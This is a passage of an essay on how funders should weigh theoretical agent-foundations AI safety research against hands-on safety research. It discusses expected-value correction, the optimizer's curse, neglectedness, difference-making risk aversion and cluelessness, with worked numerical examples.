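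Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained the correction in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate corrected for this by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would get about 4.0, and one with a hundred would get about 4.9.

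For a research programme, the equivalent of the site's average is a prior, which is what someone would expect of such a programme before looking at its details. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow bell curves, the corrected value is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). For example, if the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 2 whose error also has a standard deviation of 1 is corrected to 1.

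If the error is instead as large as the estimate itself, X, the corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01. Larger estimates therefore count for less, which weakens the argument that agent foundations must be valuable because it has a tiny chance of affecting an enormous outcome.

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that estimates need correcting, but denied that a bell curve or a log-normal curve suits claims about enormous outcomes. If extreme values are more common than those curves imply, the correction reduces very large estimates less. He also pointed out that Karnofsky was criticising a way of calculating expected value, not the goal of maximising it. Dario Amodei, who did the mathematics for the post and later co-founded Anthropic, thought the practical objection was more serious. He wrote that expected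 value may be the right goal, but that people who write down explicit probabilities and payoffs often mislead themselves.

Picking the option with the highest estimate adds another error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this option tends to disappoint even if the estimates are right on average, because it is likely to be one that somebody overestimated. If three programmes are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation, the highest estimate will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too high. With thirty programmes, it will be about 2 standard deviations too high. In a correction to one of their figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. The disappointment is therefore worst in a near tie, such as 0.018m against 0.020m.

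*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, explains that the curse makes people over-optimistic about the option they choose, which may still be the best one. But the ranking of options can change if some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worried about this when people compare AI safety research with cash transfers, whose short-term benefits are much easier to estimate.

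To see whether the correction hurts the theory programme or the hands-on programme more, suppose a funder has a prior for the q of AI safety work in general and, for each programme, gives that prior the same weight as the programme's own estimate.

| Prior for q | Hands-on programme (first estimate: q = 0.52, worth 0.020m) | Theory (first estimate: q = 0.95, worth 0.018m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.015m | 0.008m |
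| 0.50 | 0.010m | 0.009m |
| 0.60 | 0.060m | 0.011m |

The theory's expected value falls by roughly half in every row, because 0.95 is an extreme figure with little evidence behind it. The hands-on programme's expected value triples if the funder thinks safety work usually helps, and becomes negative if the funder thinks it usually doesn't.

The theory's p of 0.02 also needs correcting, because it is a guess about a field whose work companies have hardly used, whereas anyone can see whether companies use a training method. If we lower p to 0.01 to reflect that record, the theory's values in the table halve, and the hands-on programme has the higher expected value whenever the prior for q is above about 0.49. So the correction favours practical work unless the funder already believes that such work does more harm than good.

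The result depends on the prior, which people can reasonably disagree about. Karnofsky asked whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. Agent foundations could likewise be compared with other AI safety research, pure mathematics or philosophy. One of his readers calculated how much such choices matter, using a charity that supposedly saves a life for $100 and ranks in the top 5% of its class. A typical charity in that class needs about $4,500 to save a life if cost-effectiveness varies within the class by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if it varies by a factor of 10.

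Independent evidence makes the prior matter less, since averaging four independent estimates halves the error of a single one. Arguments for the theory's high q come mostly from a small group of people who share many assumptions, so they reduce the error less than independent arguments would.

### What one more researcher or dollar adds

The comparison so far assumes that both programmes cost the same. Theory is often cheaper, because theorists mainly need salaries, while hands-on researchers also need computing power. If the hands-on programme costs ten times as much, the money that buys 0.018m from theoretical work buys only 0.002m from hands-on work. The hands-on programme would then need a q of 0.68 to match theory.

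Neglectedness can also favor theoretical research. Suppose a field's total value grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, so that each newcomer adds less than the last. One more person then adds 20 times as much to a field of 30 as to an otherwise identical field of 600. The same multiplier applies to harm if the field's q is below one half. A field may also be small because people looked at it and weren't impressed. In 2017 Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size.

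In 2025, the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw much more room for growth. It thought existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many alignment theorists, and that most of the problems in its own plan didn't depend on each other. But these problems come mainly from complexity theory and learning theory, and concern ways to train honest AI. They are much closer to application than the five-and-ten problem.

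A researcher's abilities can easily outweigh a small difference between programmes. If a good mathematician would be a tenth as productive as an engineer at running experiments, the hands-on programme's 0.020m falls to 0.002m for her.

The comparison also depends on what the theorist would otherwise have done. She gives up quite a lot of safety work if she would have built good evaluations, but none if she would have stayed in pure mathematics. AISI planned to fund experts who weren't yet working on alignment, so they would give up little safety work.

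Timing affects researchers and funders differently. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that people who can already work on preventing an AI takeover should focus on scenarios in which AI research is fully automated within a few years. It suggests that funders should look somewhat further ahead, because money takes time to turn into organisations and trained researchers. Slow theory is more likely to be ready in those later scenarios, so a funder may have more reason to support it than an experienced researcher has to switch to it.

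Money is also less scarce than it was. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. Its staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they now spend more time seeking out projects to fill gaps, and that they closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. When expert attention is the bottleneck, a theory that takes weeks to assess takes up more of a funder's capacity than the size of the grant suggests.

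### Why fund a mix?

If an extra dollar always did as much good as the last one, a funder maximising expected value would give everything to the programme with the highest expected value per dollar, even if the difference were small. Diminishing returns are one reason to spread the money. Another is that a funder can learn from a small grant whether a larger one would be worthwhile, which was part of Dewey's case for continuing some of MIRI's work.

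Programmes can also make each other more useful. AISI's alignment team wants theory to show why a method should work, experiments to check the theory, and engineering to make the method efficient enough to use. If engineering raised a theory's p from 0.02 to 0.1, the theory's expected value at q = 0.95 would rise from 0.018m to 0.09m. The engineers would deserve much of the credit, but they couldn't have achieved the increase without the theory.

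### How funders treated theory in 2025 and 2026

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas. It acknowledged that fundamental research often takes decades to become useful, but thought theory might still matter if AI progress slowed down or AI assistants could speed up the research. The second reason is close to Nesov's.

Open Philanthropy was much less keen on agent foundations than on some other theoretical research. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the 21 areas, set a "high bar" for research into the nature of agency and encouraged applicants with other options to choose something else. It warned that the topic had attracted interest "out of proportion to its tractability" and that Open Philanthropy's staff might not be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. Its favourite topics for researchers with strong theoretical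 backgrounds included estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal activity, a problem ARC's theorists had worked on. These judgements mostly concern p and the difficulty of assessing proposals. Open Philanthropy didn't lower the bar for agent foundations on the grounds that it was harmless.

UK AISI was more open to theory. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* deliberately favoured areas that UK AISI thought the AI safety community underrated, which is an argument from neglectedness. It also gave a reason specific to theory, which is that experiments on current models may not provide enough assurance about much more capable ones. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications and chose 60, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. By then it had £27 million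 to spend. In the first round, it screened applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability.

In 2026 EA Funds announced that its Long-Term Future Fund was closing and that a new Transformative AI Fund would back early-stage projects. It expects most grants to achieve little and an occasional big success to make up for the rest. This approach can work with a low p, but only if q is high enough.

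Funders' standard criteria don't cover this directly. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team assesses some potential projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page about research placements with the team. A project can do well on all three and still have a q below one half, unless whoever judges its importance also considers what would happen if the wrong people used it.

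## Does caution about causing harm favour low-impact research?

Maximising expected value can favour a hands-on programme over a theory programme that is far less likely to backfire. Many people would reject that choice because they mind causing harm more than missing a chance to do an equal amount of good. If that attitude is reasonable, the low impact of agent foundations might be a merit.

### Counting harm double

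*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes an attitude called difference-making risk aversion. Someone who has it dislikes risk in the difference she makes, rather than in how well the world goes. She would rather do 100 units of good for certain than take an even chance of doing 50 or 150, and she gives extra weight to the chance that her own act makes things worse.

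The simple model can represent this extra weight by multiplying every harm by a number k. A programme is then worth

p·m·(q − k(1 − q))

The table uses m = 100 and compares ordinary expected value with the value when harm counts double (k = 2).

| Option | Expected value | Value if harm counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Theory (p = 0.02, q = 0.95) | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Theory (p = 0.02, q = 0.6) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
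| Hands-on (p = 0.5, q = 0.6) | 10 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

When harm counts double, either version of the theoretical research is better than the hands-on programme. But the weaker version is now worse than doing nothing, so it is a better choice only for a funder who has to spend the money on AI safety.

The chance of use, p, still doesn't affect whether a programme's value is positive, but q must now exceed k ÷ (k + 1), which is two-thirds when k = 2. If the hands-on programme's q were 0.8, it would be worth 20 even with harm counted double, about twelve times as much as the better theory. This kind of caution therefore favours research with a high q rather than a low p.

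Difference-making risk aversion can even count against agent foundations, because it makes people dislike effort that will probably come to nothing. Suppose someone can do 50 units of good for certain or take a 1% chance of doing 10,000. The gamble has twice the expected value. But if she values good by its square root, the gamble is worth 1 to her, while the certain benefit is worth about 7.

Greaves and colleagues describe Evie, who has $1,000 to donate. She could spend it on preventing human extinction, with perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of making the difference, or on something like malaria nets. Greaves told 80,000 Hours that working on extinction risk is a "really bad idea by your lights" if you want to be certain of making a difference. Defenders of agent foundations often appeal to a small chance of affecting an enormous outcome, but that would not persuade Evie if she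 were averse to the risk of making no difference.

### Safe choices that add up badly

Greaves and colleagues argue that people who want the world to go well shouldn't be averse to risk in their own contribution at all. One of their arguments is roughly as follows. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed, and if someone does nothing, the world will be worth 10 points on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 points either way. Option B adds nothing on heads and 22 points on tails. If she is averse enough to risk in her own contribution, she picks A. But A leaves the world at 20 or 10 with equal chances, while B leaves it at 22 or 10 with equal chances, so B is plainly better for the world.

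The attitude can also lead a group to an outcome that is certainly worse. In another of their examples, Rio and Renzo each choose between two ways of saving lives. The safe one saves two people but does a small amount of harm, say the equivalent of half a life. The risky one saves either four people or nobody, and if both men choose it, exactly one of them succeeds. Each man prefers the safe option, so together they do the equivalent of saving three lives. If both had taken the risk, they would certainly have saved four.

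The same could happen to two people funding AI safety. Suppose one hands-on project does 10 units of good if AI companies cooperate and 4 units of harm if they race, another does the reverse, and the two futures are equally likely. If both funders count harm triple, they value either project at −1, so each instead funds a theory project that does 1 unit of good for certain. Together they do 2 units of good, but funding both hands-on projects would have done a net 6 in either future.

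Real projects seldom offset each other this neatly. If both risked doing harm by bringing advanced AI closer, they would probably do harm in the same circumstances, and funding both would make the outcome riskier. Greaves and colleagues note that a group can avoid this problem if its members care about the difference they make together. But they ask why the group should be two people and not everyone, and anyone who cares about the difference that everyone makes together is close to simply caring how the world goes.

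*Better difference-making views* tries to repair the attitude. One suggestion is to ignore which outcome of one option coincides with which outcome of another. In the coin example, someone who compared the worst outcome of A with the worst of B, and the best with the best, would choose B. Another suggestion is to stop treating inaction as the default. That seems sensible for research, because for a mathematician who already works on agent foundations, "doing nothing" could mean either leaving for another field or carrying on with her current work.

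People who want to avoid risk to the world, rather than the risk of causing harm themselves, have no special reason to prefer low-impact research. Suppose that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A hands-on programme would prevent the catastrophe in 4% of all cases and cause one in another 2%, while a theory programme would prevent it in 0.1% and never cause one. The hands-on programme lowers the risk to 18%, and the theory programme lowers it to 19.9%. Someone who above all wants to avoid a catastrophe should choose the hands-on programme, even though only that programme could be to blame for one.

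Anyone who recommends agent foundations only because it is unlikely to backfire has an even stronger reason to recommend inaction. The backfire probability, p(1 − q), is zero when p is zero. It is 0.1% for the better theory in the table, so by this standard doing the research is worse than not doing it. To justify the research, a defender also has to argue that the expected good is worth the risk, which depends on q.

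### A range instead of a number

The calculations so far have used a single number for q, but Greaves doubts that people can always supply one. In cases of complex cluelessness, where there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, Greaves suggests representing someone's beliefs with a set of probability functions. Each function gives an act its own expected value, so the act has a range of expected values.

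In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) uses such ranges to assess attempts to improve the long-term future. He thinks people can't conceive of many of the outcomes that matter. He also thinks the evidence doesn't support any one number in the range over the others. According to his 2026 summary of the argument, the range isn't a margin of error around a true value that more thought would reveal. A funder therefore can't just take the average, as they could if they thought a q of 0.4 and a q of 0.7 were equally likely.

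For agent foundations, plausible values of q run from about 0.4 to 0.9. If 25 units are at stake, a theory that people use is worth between −5 and +20. Multiplying by p = 0.02 gives a range from −0.1 to +0.4, which is fifty times narrower but still includes zero, as it would for any smaller p. Low impact therefore reduces the expected benefit or harm, but it doesn't show whether the work is good or bad.

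One advantage of a narrow range is that a small but reliable benefit can make all of it positive. Suppose that paying for theory also trains mathematicians who go on to do other useful work, and that this is certain to be worth 0.2. The theory's range becomes +0.1 to +0.6. But the programme is then justified mainly by the training, not the theorems. A reliable side effect of −0.5 would make the whole range negative just as easily.

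The table compares the theory with a hands-on programme that is equally valuable if used but much more likely to be used.

| Value if used | Do nothing | Theory (p = 0.02) | Hands-on (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| +20 | 0 | +0.4 | +10 |

The theory is never the best option, because the hands-on programme does more good if the work would help, and doing nothing is better if the work would do harm. The standard rules for handling ranges don't support choosing the theory as a compromise either.

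One such rule, which Greaves and colleagues describe, gives some weight to the lowest expected value in the range and the rest to the highest. More cautious people give the lowest value more weight. With the figures above, anyone who gives it less than 80% of the weight should choose the hands-on programme, and anyone who gives it more should do nothing.

Under the rule that Greaves finds most promising, an act is definitely impermissible if, under every probability function in the set, some alternative has a higher expected value. The theory meets this condition, leaving aside the case where the value if used is exactly zero, so it is definitely impermissible. Doing nothing and the hands-on programme each have the highest expected value under some of the functions, so the rule gives no definite answer for them.

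These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the same person could do either kind of work, which is often false. A logician who would be bad at training neural networks is choosing only between theory and inaction, and neither is definitely impermissible for her. The second is that both kinds of work would be worth the same if people used them. If the theory had a better range, it could be preferable, but not because of its distance from practice.

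### Are the ranges too wide?

Steven Byrnes thinks that cluelessness about an action's consequences is a convincing objection only when a strong case for the benefits is matched by an equally strong case for the harms. A vague worry that anything could happen shouldn't cancel a specific benefit. A firefighter, for example, still uses the hose even though nobody can foresee everything that wetting a wall might lead to.

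Byrnes thinks most technical safety research has no serious downside. If that were true of agent foundations, a theory that people used might be worth between 0 and +20, and the work would be at least as good as doing nothing on every estimate. But agent foundations could do harm by helping people build more effective agents with bad goals. Byrnes's reply also applies to a lot of hands-on research, so it doesn't favour low-impact research.

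DiGiovanni would also resist the appeal to confidence. He accepts that people forecast near-term political events better than chance. But he thinks this is little evidence about whether their intuitions can track the total consequences of an act, because there are reasons to think those intuitions are reliable and reasons to think they are misleading, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

The ranges also narrow if we doubt that most acts have large lasting effects. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that the probability of a long-term effect often falls quickly as the size of the effect grows. In Thorstad's example, the possible effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation equivalent to ten lives saved, so the chance of doing more good than saving fifty lives is less than one in a million.

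This would remove much of the worry about accidental disasters. But people do AI safety research because they hope for large lasting effects, so defenders of agent foundations can't apply Thorstad's argument to their own work without giving up most of its expected benefit. Thorstad allows for exceptions, such as the American survey that found about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. The survey's benefits were unusually easy to estimate because astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has comparable figures for theorems about agents.

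Others object that ranges are too permissive, because almost any choice becomes acceptable once the ranges are wide enough. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay from the competition linked to the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026, argues that it is unclear when people should stop trusting a best guess and suspend judgement instead. DiGiovanni answers that they should suspend judgement when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

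The decision can therefore depend on a very small difference. A funder whose range runs from +0.01 to +0.4 has a reason to pay for the work, but would lose that reason if the lower end were −0.01. One extra pessimistic scenario might be enough to lower it that far. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of a range are somewhat arbitrary too, but thinks picking a single number is more arbitrary.

Greaves is also unsure how much cluelessness should bother anyone. People choose degree courses and decide whether to have children with good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and few are paralysed by it. Greaves concludes that either people are too troubled by the same difficulty when they try to do good, or something else explains their discomfort.

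It seems reasonable, then, to act on a best guess even when the range includes zero. If the best guess for q is a little above one half, agent foundations has a positive expected value, though its low chance of use makes that value smaller.

### Limits on the risk people may impose

On some moral views, causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to execute twenty prisoners, but will free nineteen of them if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Greaves and colleagues observe that most philosophers think Jim should shoot, all things considered, but that many also see a strong moral reason for him not to. They think such reasons give less support to difference-making risk aversion, because people with that attitude are usually trying to be benevolent rather than to follow a rule against causing harm.

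Someone who does accept such a rule has to decide how it applies to risk. They could give harm extra weight, in which case the rule again favours a high q over a low p. Or they could limit the probability of causing serious harm, however large the expected benefit, which would make low impact a reason in favour of the research.

Suppose the limit on backfire probability is 1%. The limit allows the theory programme with p = 0.02 and q = 0.6, which has a backfire probability of 0.8%. It rules out a hands-on programme with p = 0.5 and q = 0.95, which has a backfire probability of 2.5%, even though that programme's expected value is 45 and the theory programme's is 0.4. The limit would also have to ignore trivial harms, because if small side effects count, even unused research has nearly a 50% chance of doing net harm.

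DiGiovanni's argument could make such limits more important. He says that other values, such as honesty and compassion, still apply when we are clueless about total consequences. If we can't choose between theory and hands-on work by their consequences, we might still be able to choose based on a duty not to endanger other people.

It isn't clear how strict that duty would be for researchers. A company that trains and releases a dangerous system does the harm directly, whereas a theorist's result does harm only if other people choose to misuse it. Many people would therefore hold the theorist less responsible, even if the misuse were quite likely. The people at risk from AI safety research are also largely the people it is supposed to protect. Similarly, a surgeon may perform an operation that could kill a patient who would otherwise probably die. But the patient can usually consent, and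 nobody has asked the public about either kind of research.

A limit on each project is also easy to get around. A funder could split a risky programme into grants that are each too small to have a 1% chance of causing serious harm. If researchers ran a thousand independent theory projects, each with a 0.8% chance of backfiring, about eight would backfire even though every project was within the limit. If the limit applied to the whole field instead, agent foundations could have only one such project, or about ten if q were 0.95.
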